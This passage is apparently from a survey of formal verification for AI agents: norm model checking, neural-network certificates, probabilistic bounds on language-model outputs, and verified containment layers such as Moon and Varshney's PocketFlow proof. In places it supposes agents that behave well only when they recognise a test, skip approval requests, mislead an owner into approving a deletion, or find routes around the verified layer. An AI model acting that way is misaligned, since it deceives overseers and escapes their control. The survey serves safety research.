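In all these examples, somebody wrote a model of the agents by hand, and the model might not match the agents' code. Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, avoid part of this problem by running the agents' actual programs inside the checker. These are belief-desire-intention programs, in which an agent stores its beliefs and goals explicitly and picks actions by rules such as "if you want to eat and believe that both sticks are on the table, pick up the right one". A formula can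 then refer to an agent's beliefs, and the checker looks them up in the agent's data.

The agents act within an organisation, itself a program, that detects violations and applies sanctions using the "counts-as" rules described earlier. In the case study, three agents sit around a table with three sticks and need two each to eat. If everyone picks up the stick on the right first, nobody can get a second one. The norms therefore require some agents to start on the left, and the organisation takes food away from violators. Dennis and colleagues checked three properties with three kinds of agents:

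| Property | Agents that obey | Identical agents that all start on the right | Agents that act almost at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadlock | True (40 min) | False (2 min) | False (16 s) |
| A punished agent never has food again | True (40 min) | True (30 min) | False (11 s) |
| A violator either stays without food or eventually earns a reward | True (1 h 7 min) | True (1 h 2 min) | True (15 h) |

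The failure in the middle row points to a loophole. One rule punishes a violator by removing its food, while another gives food to any agent that has none and has put down both sticks. An agent can therefore undo its punishment by putting its stick down. The programmed agents never do this, because they keep their sticks until they have eaten.

Obedient agents revealed a different fault. In an early version, an agent that reached for a stick already in use got no reply from the organisation. In some runs it then assumed that it had the stick and reached for the other one, violating the protocol it was trying to follow. Dennis and colleagues point out that this bug would have been difficult to find with agents whose internals are unknown, because such agents violate the protocol anyway. It therefore makes sense to check an organisation both with agents that try to comply and with agents that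 might do anything.

Model checking is slow when it runs real programs, since a single transition may execute a lot of Java code. The 40-minute checks covered only 8,214 states, or three to four a second.

In later work, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied this kind of checking to ethical choices. They gave an agent a ranking of ethical principles and verified that, when no plan satisfies all of them, the agent picks the most ethical plan available according to its own beliefs. The result covers only the agent's reasoning from its beliefs and ranking to a plan, so a verified unmanned aircraft that mistakes a road for an empty field can still land on the road.

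### When some agents disobey

Often nobody has the other agents' programs, and we know only that some of them may ignore the rules. To identify whose compliance matters, Ågotnes and colleagues call a group of agents sufficient if the objective holds whenever its members comply, whatever the others do. A group is necessary if the objective can hold only when all its members comply.

They illustrate this with four people who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Ann needs the printer and a PC, Bob the printer and a scanner, Carol a scanner and a PC, and Dan only a scanner. (The original uses letters instead of names.) The norm is that each person releases everything once they have had all the items they need at the same time, and the objective is that everyone keeps getting their turn. Ann's and Bob's compliance is necessary, because either could keep the only printer. It is not sufficient,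 because Carol and Dan could keep both scanners, but it becomes sufficient if either Carol or Dan also complies.

The system's resilience is the largest number k such that the objective is still met whichever k agents break the norm. Here it is zero, since Ann alone can block the objective. If she leaves, resilience rises to one, because any two of the remaining three agents are enough to meet the objective. For an office with several automated agents, this is more informative than a proof that the objective is met if everyone complies.

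More compliance always helps with universal objectives, which require something of every run, such as "no file is deleted without approval". But it can defeat an objective that requires something to remain possible, such as that there is always some way to shut the office agent down. If the only way is for the clean-up program to terminate it, and a norm forbids programs to terminate one another, the objective holds only as long as the clean-up program would break the norm.

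Counting disobedient agents ignores how serious their violations are. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues rank states by the severity of the norms violated in them. They avoid numerical penalties because, if a robbery typically carries six months in prison and a murder 25 years, adding up penalties makes one murder equivalent to 50 robberies. In their ranking, no number of minor violations outweighs a more severe one. A standard model checker can then check, for example, whether the coast guard can always intercept or report a boat without violating any norm above a given severity. But their algorithm compares states in pairs, and a model with 870,000 states would have about 750 billion pairs. It also requires norms that do not conflict.

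### How hard these questions are

Complexity theory gives the cost of each question in the worst case. For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, but all known algorithms need exponential time in the worst case. For a co-NP-complete problem, the same is true of a "no". The results for norms come from Ågotnes and colleagues, and those for changes to agents' actions from Galimullin and colleagues:

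| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the model satisfy a branching-time temporal formula? | Polynomial |
| Does it satisfy an ATL formula after given actions are granted or revoked? | Polynomial with full information |
| Can some set of grants or revocations, within a size limit, make the formula true? | NP-complete |
| Is this group sufficient? | co-NP-complete, but polynomial for universal objectives |
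| Is this group necessary? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a set of norms for which this group is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Sufficiency is hard to check in general because the checker may have to try every combination of other agents who comply, about a million with 20 other agents. For a universal objective, it can check only the case where none of them comply, since further compliance only removes runs. Designing norms, a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, is probably harder still because it combines a search for norms with a check against every pattern of compliance.

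These results give running time in terms of the size of the state graph, so a polynomial-time check can still be impractical. An input file that describes ten agents in a few pages can produce a graph with 10¹³ states. In terms of the file's length, even checking formulas about time and knowledge is PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP.

### What current tools accept and return

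The tools differ most in what the engineer has to supply:

| Tool | Input | Properties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | Agents with local states, actions, protocols and evolution functions | Time, knowledge, strategies, correct functioning | True or false, with a counterexample or witness where possible |
| còir in Maude | Norms with triggers and deadlines, plus a model of the environment | Temporal formulas that can mention violations | True, or a run that breaks the formula |
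| Dennis and colleagues' framework | Agent programs and an organisation program | Temporal formulas about stored beliefs | True or false for the programs as written |
| NorMC | A state graph with forbidden transitions | Temporal objectives when chosen groups comply | Whether the property holds |
| VITAMIN | State graphs for single systems or for groups of agents | Several logics, including strategies and knowledge | Whether the property holds |

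NorMC implements the compliance logic of Ågotnes and colleagues. *VITAMIN* (2024) is modular, so a developer can add a type of model or a logic without rewriting the rest. It accepts Kripke structures and the interpreted systems on which MCMAS is based.

The latest public release of MCMAS is version 1.3.0, according to Imperial College London, and it still includes the operators for correct behaviour. By default, MCMAS allows a strategy to prescribe different actions in states that the agent cannot tell apart. It could therefore report that a human supervisor can stop an agent even if she would have to guess which of two servers to switch off. An option for "uniform" strategies excludes such guesses.

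Imperial College London's *Software*, a list of the laboratory's tools, includes several experimental extensions. MCMAS-P verifies systems with an unbounded number of agents, and MCMAS-OP verifies systems that agents may join or leave while running. Another program automatically injects faults into an MCMAS input file, so the engineer does not have to write each faulty receiver by hand. The laboratory also maintains separate verifiers for agents controlled by neural networks, which have no written protocol for the checker to read.

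## Proving things about a learned model

MCMAS reads an agent's decision rule from its input file, which lists the actions available in each local state. Nobody can write such a list for an agent run by a neural network, because the network's decision rule is a long calculation whose coefficients, the weights, come from training. No part of that calculation is recognisably about approvals. One response is to assume the network may choose any action and to verify the software around it. Other methods try to prove or estimate properties of the network itself.

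### Certificates for a region of inputs

A neural-network verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

The usual example is an image classifier. X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the correct label. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier has to analyze the whole set at once.

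Many networks consist of units that compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the office agent deletes a file whenever y is above 1.5, and an engineer wants to prove that this never happens for x in that range. The quickest method tracks only the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. Since h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, this method can show only that y lies between 0 and 2, so the proof fails. The network is still safe, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The method misses this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although they cannot both be positive.

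Splitting the range at 0 fixes the proof. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods based on rough bounds can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. The best current tools use tighter bounds than these intervals and split only where the bounds are too loose.

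Each unit whose input can be either positive or negative may need a split, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode the puzzle of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are 0 for false and 1 for true. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 if it is true. With one unit per clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause. A few more units can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

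### What current verifiers can handle

Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical networks, so the field runs an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182, so it settled 94 per cent. This rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because researchers propose problems that they expect a verifier to have some chance of solving.

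The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Neural safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The controlled system stays within a safe set of states |
| Classifier of sentences | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the same class |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice to turn is acceptable throughout a range of flight states |
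| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to chosen pixels |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel vary, so they cover little of the network's behaviour. The aircraft networks have just 300 units and five inputs, but the properties cover wide ranges of those inputs, and the first attempts to check them took between seconds and days.

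The two vision transformers are the networks in the competition most like a language model, because language models are also transformers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, limited them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They label about 60 per cent of images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times as large, and the property verified for the vision transformers concerns small changes to pixels, which is unrelated to a norm about deleting files.

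Networks trained to be easy to verify still give more correct answers than a verifier can prove stable under small changes to the input. One classifier in the competition labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 per cent that the correct label would survive any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent could be proved stable against changes of that size.

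These proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They recorded none for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This count misses some errors, because a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round at every step, so a network proved to satisfy a property by a narrow margin may violate it when deployed. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output proofs that a separate program could check.

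### From a stable classifier to a norm

The sentence classifier comes closest to a norm that people care about. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, and one version of the classifier has to recognise such questions. Its designers generated variants of each question in a dataset, with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings. They used another network, Sentence-BERT, to represent every variant as a point with 30 coordinates, and found the smallest box containing the points. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question.

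A chatbot with such a proof could still fail to disclose what it is. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. A box may also contain points that correspond to sentences with a different meaning, or to no sentence at all. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT or what the chatbot does after the classifier recognises the question. An office agent that used a certified classifier to recognise approval emails would have the same gaps, and some people would also write emails specifically to fall inside a box.

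### Networks that act again and again

A certificate covers one pass through the network, but an agent's output changes its surroundings, which supply the next input. Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues have put ReLU networks into models of agents and environments, where each network replaces a written protocol. To check several steps, a verifier can link copies of the network, one per step, through the model of the environment. Over 20 steps, a network with 300 units becomes a problem with 6,000 units. This works for a fixed number of steps, but without a limit, even whether the system can reach a given state is undecidable.

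Induction can sometimes remove the limit. In the benchmark on neural safety certificates, a network marks out a set of states. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set is safe and that the controller's next action always keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe however long it runs. The control tasks have between two and six state variables, and the proof relies on a model of how those variables change. No one has such a short list of variables for an office, where an agent's next input may be any email.

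The 2026 competition also introduced a format in which a property can refer to the same network more than once, such as monotonicity, which requires that a larger input give a larger output. The format could also express the requirement that a network give the same output whether or not its input contains a sign that somebody is watching. For a small network and a well-defined sign, a verifier might settle whether the requirement holds, which tests alone cannot do.

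### Obligations for agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule from states to actions, by collecting rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine this with deontic logic. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a grid of city blocks to a hospital. It gets 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The designers also want it to keep away from a children's playground:

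⊗[drone cstit: P≥0.75 (¬ eventually playground)].

The part in round brackets is written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal logic. It requires that at least 75 per cent of possible flights never enter the playground. "Cstit" means "sees to it that", and adding ⊗ changes this to "the drone ought to see to it that". The formula is true if every optimal action (one with the highest expected total reward) guarantees the condition in brackets.

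Judging actions one at a time gives odd results for an agent with a plan. Without wind, the drone's best first move might take it to a junction where one turn avoids the playground and the other crosses it. The first move alone doesn't guarantee that the drone avoids the playground, but if the safe turn also has the higher reward, a drone that follows an optimal policy will take it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a strategic "ought", which is true if every optimal policy guarantees the result when the agent keeps following it.

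Their model checker can check whether such formulas hold in systems with tens of thousands of states. If the policy violates an obligation, a second algorithm adjusts it in small steps to maximize expected reward while meeting the obligation. They prefer this to penalizing the agent for entering the playground, because the balance between penalties becomes more arbitrary as moral conflicts accumulate. They demonstrate the algorithms on grid worlds and finite models that approximate neural policies.

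In this logic, an obligation depends on the rewards. The drone's rewards include nothing about the playground, so if the shortest route crosses it, the formula is false and the drone has no obligation to stay away. Most people would say that the drone does have the obligation and its rewards are wrong. The check is useful for finding that mismatch, but a result of "true" means only that the rewards and the norm agree.

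It also concerns optimal policies, but training may produce a policy that is good without being optimal. The 0.7 probability that a move succeeds is an assumption about the wind, and the 75 per cent threshold would allow 250 flights in 1,000 over the playground. For an office agent, somebody would have to replace the grid with a model of what colleagues write and how they react, and keep that model to tens of thousands of states.

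### Sound bounds on one prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and so to every possible response. Since nearly any text has some probability, however small, it is usually impossible to prove that the model never produces a bad response, but we can still ask how likely one is.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute bounds on that probability for a single prompt. They need access to the model's token probabilities and a program, the oracle, that decides whether a complete response is acceptable. Their algorithm keeps a tree of partial responses and repeats two steps:

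1. Pick the most probable response that is still unresolved.
2. If it is complete, let the oracle judge it. If not, run the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and add these continuations to the tree.

Suppose that after a few rounds the acceptable complete responses have a total probability of 0.60 and the unacceptable ones 0.12. The remaining 0.28 belongs to unresolved responses. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore at least 0.60, if all the unresolved responses prove unacceptable, and at most 0.88, if they all prove acceptable. These bounds are sound, which means that the true value always lies between them. If the owner requires 0.90, the prompt has already failed, even though the algorithm hasn't resolved the remaining 0.28.

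Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task and a threshold of 0.90. On the prompts that invite toxic text, Llama-3.3-70B was certifiably below the threshold for 279, certifiably at or above it for one, and unresolved for 20. Verification took about two minutes per prompt. With the same budget, a method based on random sampling certified only 34 of the 279 failures.

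"Safe" in this test allows one bad response in ten. Responses had at most 32 tokens, about two dozen words, because the tree grows rapidly with length. The bounds hold only for one set of weights, one way of choosing tokens and one exact prompt. They are also no more reliable than the oracle, which for toxicity was another neural network. An agent's prompt changes with every email and tool result, so the same prompt may never recur.

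The method's results suggest that people who supervise a model by reading its reasoning can miss risks in its final answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning from two models that were writing code, then computed bounds for the final answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer still counted as risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

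### Confidence intervals over many prompts

Researchers cover more than one prompt by describing a probability distribution over prompts and drawing samples from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing these distributions. The user lays out scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be types of road, weather and manoeuvre. The program then draws random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts or images. In one application, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice for right turns in the rain at least 90 per cent of the time.

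Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical results of this kind are the strongest possible for deployed language models, because methods that analyse the weights do not scale, lose precision and need access that suppliers refuse. BEAVER is a partial exception for short responses from open models, and Lumos can call BEAVER on individual prompts. Even then, generalizing from the sampled prompts to all prompts remains a statistical inference.

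Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, apply the approach to whole conversations. They link related questions in a graph and sample sequences of questions, some of which lead towards a dangerous request. For each scenario and type of sequence, they held 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any answer was dangerous, and computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a dangerous answer. For Amazon's Nova Premier, the median interval in some of the cybercrime tests was 0 to 7.1 per cent, which is the result when all 50 conversations are harmless. For DeepSeek-R1, it reached 72.1 to 93.5 per cent.

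The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval for cybercrime was 2.8 to 20.5 per cent when the questions came in random order, some with a standard jailbreak attached. It was 19.5 to 46.7 per cent when the conversation moved through related questions and ended near the dangerous request. Either interval is incomplete as a statement of the model's risk unless the distribution is given with it. The researchers chose both distributions to imitate attackers, so neither describes what users do.

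A 95 per cent interval can also miss the true value. The main tests by Wang and colleagues combine 68 scenarios, four types of sequence and six models, which makes 1,632 intervals. On average, up to 5 per cent of these, or about 80, could miss. BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt have no such error rate. Wang and colleagues' intervals also don't account for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge, because they estimate how often GPT-4o would call a conversation dangerous.

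Moon and Varshney rank guarantees over a stated distribution, which they call "distributional", above tests on a fixed list and below guarantees for every possible action. They say that no method applied to the AI itself can reach that highest level. A certificate for a small network does reach it, but only inside the certified region.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the office agent handles 3,000 independent test requests without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the general formula, which also covers tests with violations. One violation in the 3,000 requests would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

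An agent with a rate of 0.1 per cent would commit about 1,000 violations in a million runs. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a violation, and would have to start again after an update to the model.

Even the 0.1 per cent bound holds only if deployment resembles the test. If the 3,000 requests are variations on 30 templates, they are not independent samples of real office requests, and the true bound could be far weaker. If colleagues learn that the agent gives in when they claim to be in a hurry, they will send more such requests than the test contained. And an agent that recognises tests may behave well in all 3,000 because it is being tested.

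Safety guarantees weaken as tasks get longer. If each step of a task is safe with probability 0.999 whatever came before, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses this exponential decline in multi-turn conversations. It obtains better bounds by grouping similar conversation states, but it requires further assumptions about how safety carries over from turn to turn.

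Testers can find rare failures with fewer runs by sampling from a modified model that fails more often. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. If 100 of 1,000 responses from the modified model are harmful, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated rate is 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, for single questions to models that do not write out their reasoning. The method gives an estimate, not a bound, and the estimate can be far too low if the modified model hardly ever fails in one of the ways the original does.

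### Small models learned from logs

Another approach replaces the learned model with a simpler one that a model checker can analyze. An engineer groups the agent's logged behaviour into a few states, counts the transitions between them, and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a state graph with a probability on every transition. Existing tools can check it against properties written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL to the text that a language model generates.

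For example, in 10,000 logged requests, the office agent might wait for approval 9,990 times and delete the file without approval ten times, reporting nine of those ten deletions. In the resulting chain, an unapproved deletion has probability 0.001 and goes unreported with probability 0.1, so the probability of an unreported deletion is 0.0001. A model checker would confirm that this is below 0.0002.

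The calculation is exact, but it uses estimated probabilities. One silence in ten cases is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 39 per cent. If the true rate is that high, the probability of an unreported deletion is almost 0.0004 and the confirmed property is false. A reliable check would have to account for the uncertainty about every transition in its result, and the transitions that matter most for a norm about violations have the fewest examples.

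A transition that never occurs in the logs gets probability zero unless the engineer allows for it. A chain learned from the 3,000 clean runs would therefore contain no unapproved deletion, and the checker would prove that the agent always obtains approval, even though the runs support only the bound of 0.1 per cent.

A Markov chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, whereas a language model responds to the whole text so far. Suppose the agent skips asking for approval one time in ten after an owner has complained about being asked, and otherwise always asks. If complaints precede 1 per cent of the logged requests, the chain shows an overall skip rate of 0.1 per cent, as in the example. In a department where half of the requests follow a complaint, the rate would be 5 per cent. Adding separate states for "complained" and "not complained" would solve this, but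 the engineer would first have to suspect that complaints matter.

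## Proving what the surrounding software allows

A language model produces only text. It can delete a file only because an ordinary program reads the text and carries out the deletion. An engineer can assume the model might request anything and prove from the program's source code that the program never carries out a forbidden request, without having to predict the model's behavior from tests or logs.

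Moon and Varshney call this containment verification. The proof holds even if the learned model is misaligned. They compare the approach to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost.

### Any action at every step

The proof starts from a fixed list of possible actions. For the office agent, the list might contain ask(f), archive(f) and delete(f) for every file f. In the program verifier Dafny, the learned model appears as a method that returns an action but has no body, so the proof can't rely on how the model chooses. Dafny accepts the proof only if it works for every action on the list, because the method could return any of them. Verification engineers call this assumption "havoc".

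The assumption covers plans as well as single bad choices. Moon and Varshney allow the learned model to be any function from the history so far to the next action. It could behave perfectly for 1,000 steps and then request the deletion of every file, or behave well only when the history contains signs of a test. The proof also holds if the model chooses at random, because each run is still one sequence of actions and the proof covers all sequences.

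*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) makes a similar assumption for agents that write programs instead of picking actions from a list. These programs may call further agents, up to a fixed depth. The paper proves that any program containing such calls behaves exactly like some ordinary program in the same language. If the language's type system guarantees that ordinary programs can access only the files they receive, for example, the guarantee also covers the programs the agent writes. The proof assumes that the learned model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

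### Matching the program to a specification

A real program has databases, error messages and retries, which make it hard to see whether it obeys a policy. So Moon and Varshney first prove that a much simpler machine, the abstract specification, obeys the policy. Then they prove that the program refines the specification, which roughly means that the program never does anything the specification could not do.

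Suppose the owner approves a list of files before the office agent starts work. The specification's state is the set of approved files that still exist. When the specification receives delete(f), it deletes f if f is in the set, and otherwise does nothing. The program stores the same information in a database table, with one row per file and a column for approvals. A program state corresponds to a specification state if the files marked "approved" in the table are exactly the files in the set.

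Let s and s′ be the specification's states before and after a step, p and p′ the program's states, and a the requested action. Each step also produces an event, such as "deleted f" or "no effect", written e_S for the specification and e_P for the program. The policies Π_S(s, a, e_S, s′) and Π_P(p, a, e_P, p′) determine which steps are acceptable. Here, both require that any deleted file was approved in the state before the step. The program refines the specification if three conditions hold:

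1. The two initial states correspond.
2. If s and p correspond, and the program can go from p to p′ on action a with event e_P, then the specification can go from s to some s′ on the same action with a corresponding event e_S, and s′ and p′ correspond.
3. Whenever the specification's step satisfies Π_S, the matching step of the program satisfies Π_P.

Suppose the database query compares file names but ignores folders. If the owner has approved deleting "budget" in one folder, the program will also delete "budget" in another. The specification has no step that matches the second deletion, so condition 2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof. A test would find this bug only if it included two files with the same name.

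### The soundness theorem

The theorem assumes that the specification satisfies Π_S at every step, whatever actions it receives, and that the program refines the specification. It concludes that for every way of choosing actions, and every run of the program with states p₀, p₁, …, actions a₀, a₁, … and events e₀, e₁, …,

Π_P(pᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, pᵢ₊₁) holds for every i ≥ 0.

The proof applies to any run of the program, regardless of where the actions came from. The initial states of the program and the specification correspond by condition 1. Given the run's first action, the specification can make a matching step by condition 2, after which the states correspond again. The same holds for every later action, so the specification has a run with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Π_S, because the specification satisfies Π_S for all sequences of actions, and condition 3 carries this over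 to the program.

The theorem only limits what the program does. A program that refuses every request satisfies it too, so a separate argument has to show that the agent can still do its job.

### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow is an open-source framework for building LLM agents, only about 100 lines long. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph of nodes, each of which does one job, such as reading a document, and then emits a label that determines the next node. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that moves between nodes and carries out actions. The interface has four types of action, and the policy has three parts:

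- The agent reads only files in its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on a given list.
- It takes no more than a given number of steps.

The formulas behind these rules are perhaps simpler than the rules. The first requires the text of a file's path to start with the text of the workspace's path. The proof doesn't cover how the operating system reads the path, which determines whether the file is actually in the workspace. The second formula restricts only which tools the agent calls, so if the list includes an email tool, the agent may send any message to anyone.

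The language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny accepted every final proof in all four runs, including the one for the partly vacuous specification described earlier, and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path between nodes. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried larger frameworks, such as LangChain, whose interfaces may have dozens of action types.

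Dafny then translates the verified code into Python. The guarantee applies to this generated Python, so a company that runs the original PocketFlow code does not have it. Moon and Varshney also tested the generated code on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted base has five parts, and a fault in any of them could let the office agent break a norm:

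| Trusted part | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| The policy | It accepts approval from anyone in the department, not just the owner |
| The correspondence between program and specification | It matches "replaced the file with an empty one" to "no effect" |
| The interface | The agent can also reach the file server by another route |
| The code that turns text into actions | It passes on something that is not on the list of actions |
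| Dafny and its compiler | A bug produces Python that behaves differently from the verified code |

The trusted base excludes the learned model, its prompt and its training. The proof still holds if the code that turns text into actions makes mistakes, as long as it always produces an action on the list. If that code turns "archive the budget" into "delete the budget", the program still checks for approval.

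The assumption about the interface is the most demanding, because it concerns the whole computer, not just the verified program. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity: every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface and appear in the model as an event. If an administrator installs a plug-in that lets the agent send emails directly, the theorem is still true but does not apply to those emails. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, although sandboxes can fail too.

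### An agent with a command line

Effect exclusivity is hardest to satisfy when an action is very general. Suppose the office agent gets a new action, run(c), which sends the text c to the operating system's command line, and an engineer records the event as "ran c". The approval rule refers only to "deleted f" events, so Dafny still accepts the proof. But a command can delete any file that the agent's account can access, and the model would record this only as "ran c". The proof therefore covers only deletions made with delete(f).

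Alternatively, the engineer could require the event to list everything the command does. The policy would then cover the right deletions, but the program would have to work out the effects of c before running it. A command can start a script that starts other programs, so the proof would need a formal model of every program installed on the machine. Moon and Varshney write that a general command line "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so the guarantee is only as good as what someone can prove about the command line itself.

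*MAGS* (2026) has language models write a formal account of what programs in some domain do, then uses Dafny to verify programs that agents produce. Every verified program for graphics processors and robots also passed an independent safety check, but only 82 of the 100 verified command-line programs did. The proofs for the other 18 relied on formal rules that left out something the safety check tested.

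An engineer can avoid the problem by replacing run(c) with a few narrow actions, such as listing a folder or counting the lines in a file. The agent can then do only what the engineer thought of. This may be acceptable for an office agent that manages files, but much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from being able to run any command.

### Whether the guarantee survives a better learned model

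Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is correct for the theorem, which applies to every way of choosing actions, so a more capable model cannot produce a sequence of actions that the proof does not cover. If the supplier replaces the learned model, nobody has to repeat the proof, whereas 3,000 clean test runs are evidence only about the version tested.

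But whether the theorem's assumptions hold may matter more as the learned model improves. A second route to the file server causes no harm if the model is too weak to discover it. A stronger model might find it, so the probability of a forbidden deletion can rise even though the theorem stays the same. Moon and Varshney accept that an AI could still get past the verified layer where the running code differs from its formal description.

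The policy also covers only the agent's actions, not whether its statements are true. Suppose the office agent tells the owner that a file is a duplicate and asks her to approve deleting it, but the file is the only copy. She approves, the program finds a valid approval and deletes the file, and every step satisfies the policy. As the learned model became more persuasive, it would presumably obtain more of these approvals, so the approval rule would protect her less. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation to other methods.

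One could require every message to be truthful and use a classifier to check. *What Can Be Enforced* (2026), a theory of runtime safeguards for agents, distinguishes conditions that a program can check exactly from conditions such as "contains personal information", which only a fallible judge can assess. A proof that relied on the classifier would show only that the agent sends no message the classifier labels untruthful.

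Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together, as when two approved deletions remove a file and its only backup. The program's state can record earlier deletions, so a policy can forbid the second one, but only if someone anticipates the combination.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how easily such combinations arise when permissions have a limited number of uses. An agent has to delete A and B once each. It has two permissions, which the program tries in order: one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. Widening the first permission to "A or B" can block this task. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B but can delete A a second time, which the owner did not want.

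Agenra is a policy language whose central checker, written and verified in the proof assistant Lean, examines every tool call. To prove that a change in permissions does not block existing tasks, Shivakumar and colleagues use step-by-step matching like Moon and Varshney's, but they compare two sets of permissions. Everything the agent could do under the old set must have a match under the new one. They tested the method on 51 changes they wrote themselves, and it certified all 21 that preserved the agent's tasks and none of the 30 that did not.

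A change with such a certificate can still be unsafe. In an application that was supposed to send a report once, raising the limit to two preserved every existing task but also allowed a second report. Agenra can also require approval for one exact call. It uses up the approval before the tool runs, so the office agent would need a new one to retry a failed deletion. The checker confirms that an approval exists, but not that the person who gave it judged well.

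### Permission languages in industry

Companies already use formally verified software to decide who may do what. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS products use it at scale, according to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024). CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, accepted the language into its Sandbox, the entry level for new projects, in October 2025.

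A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. For the office agent, there might be two:

permit (principal, action == Action::"Delete", resource) when { resource.deletionApproved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Delete", resource) when { resource.legalHold };

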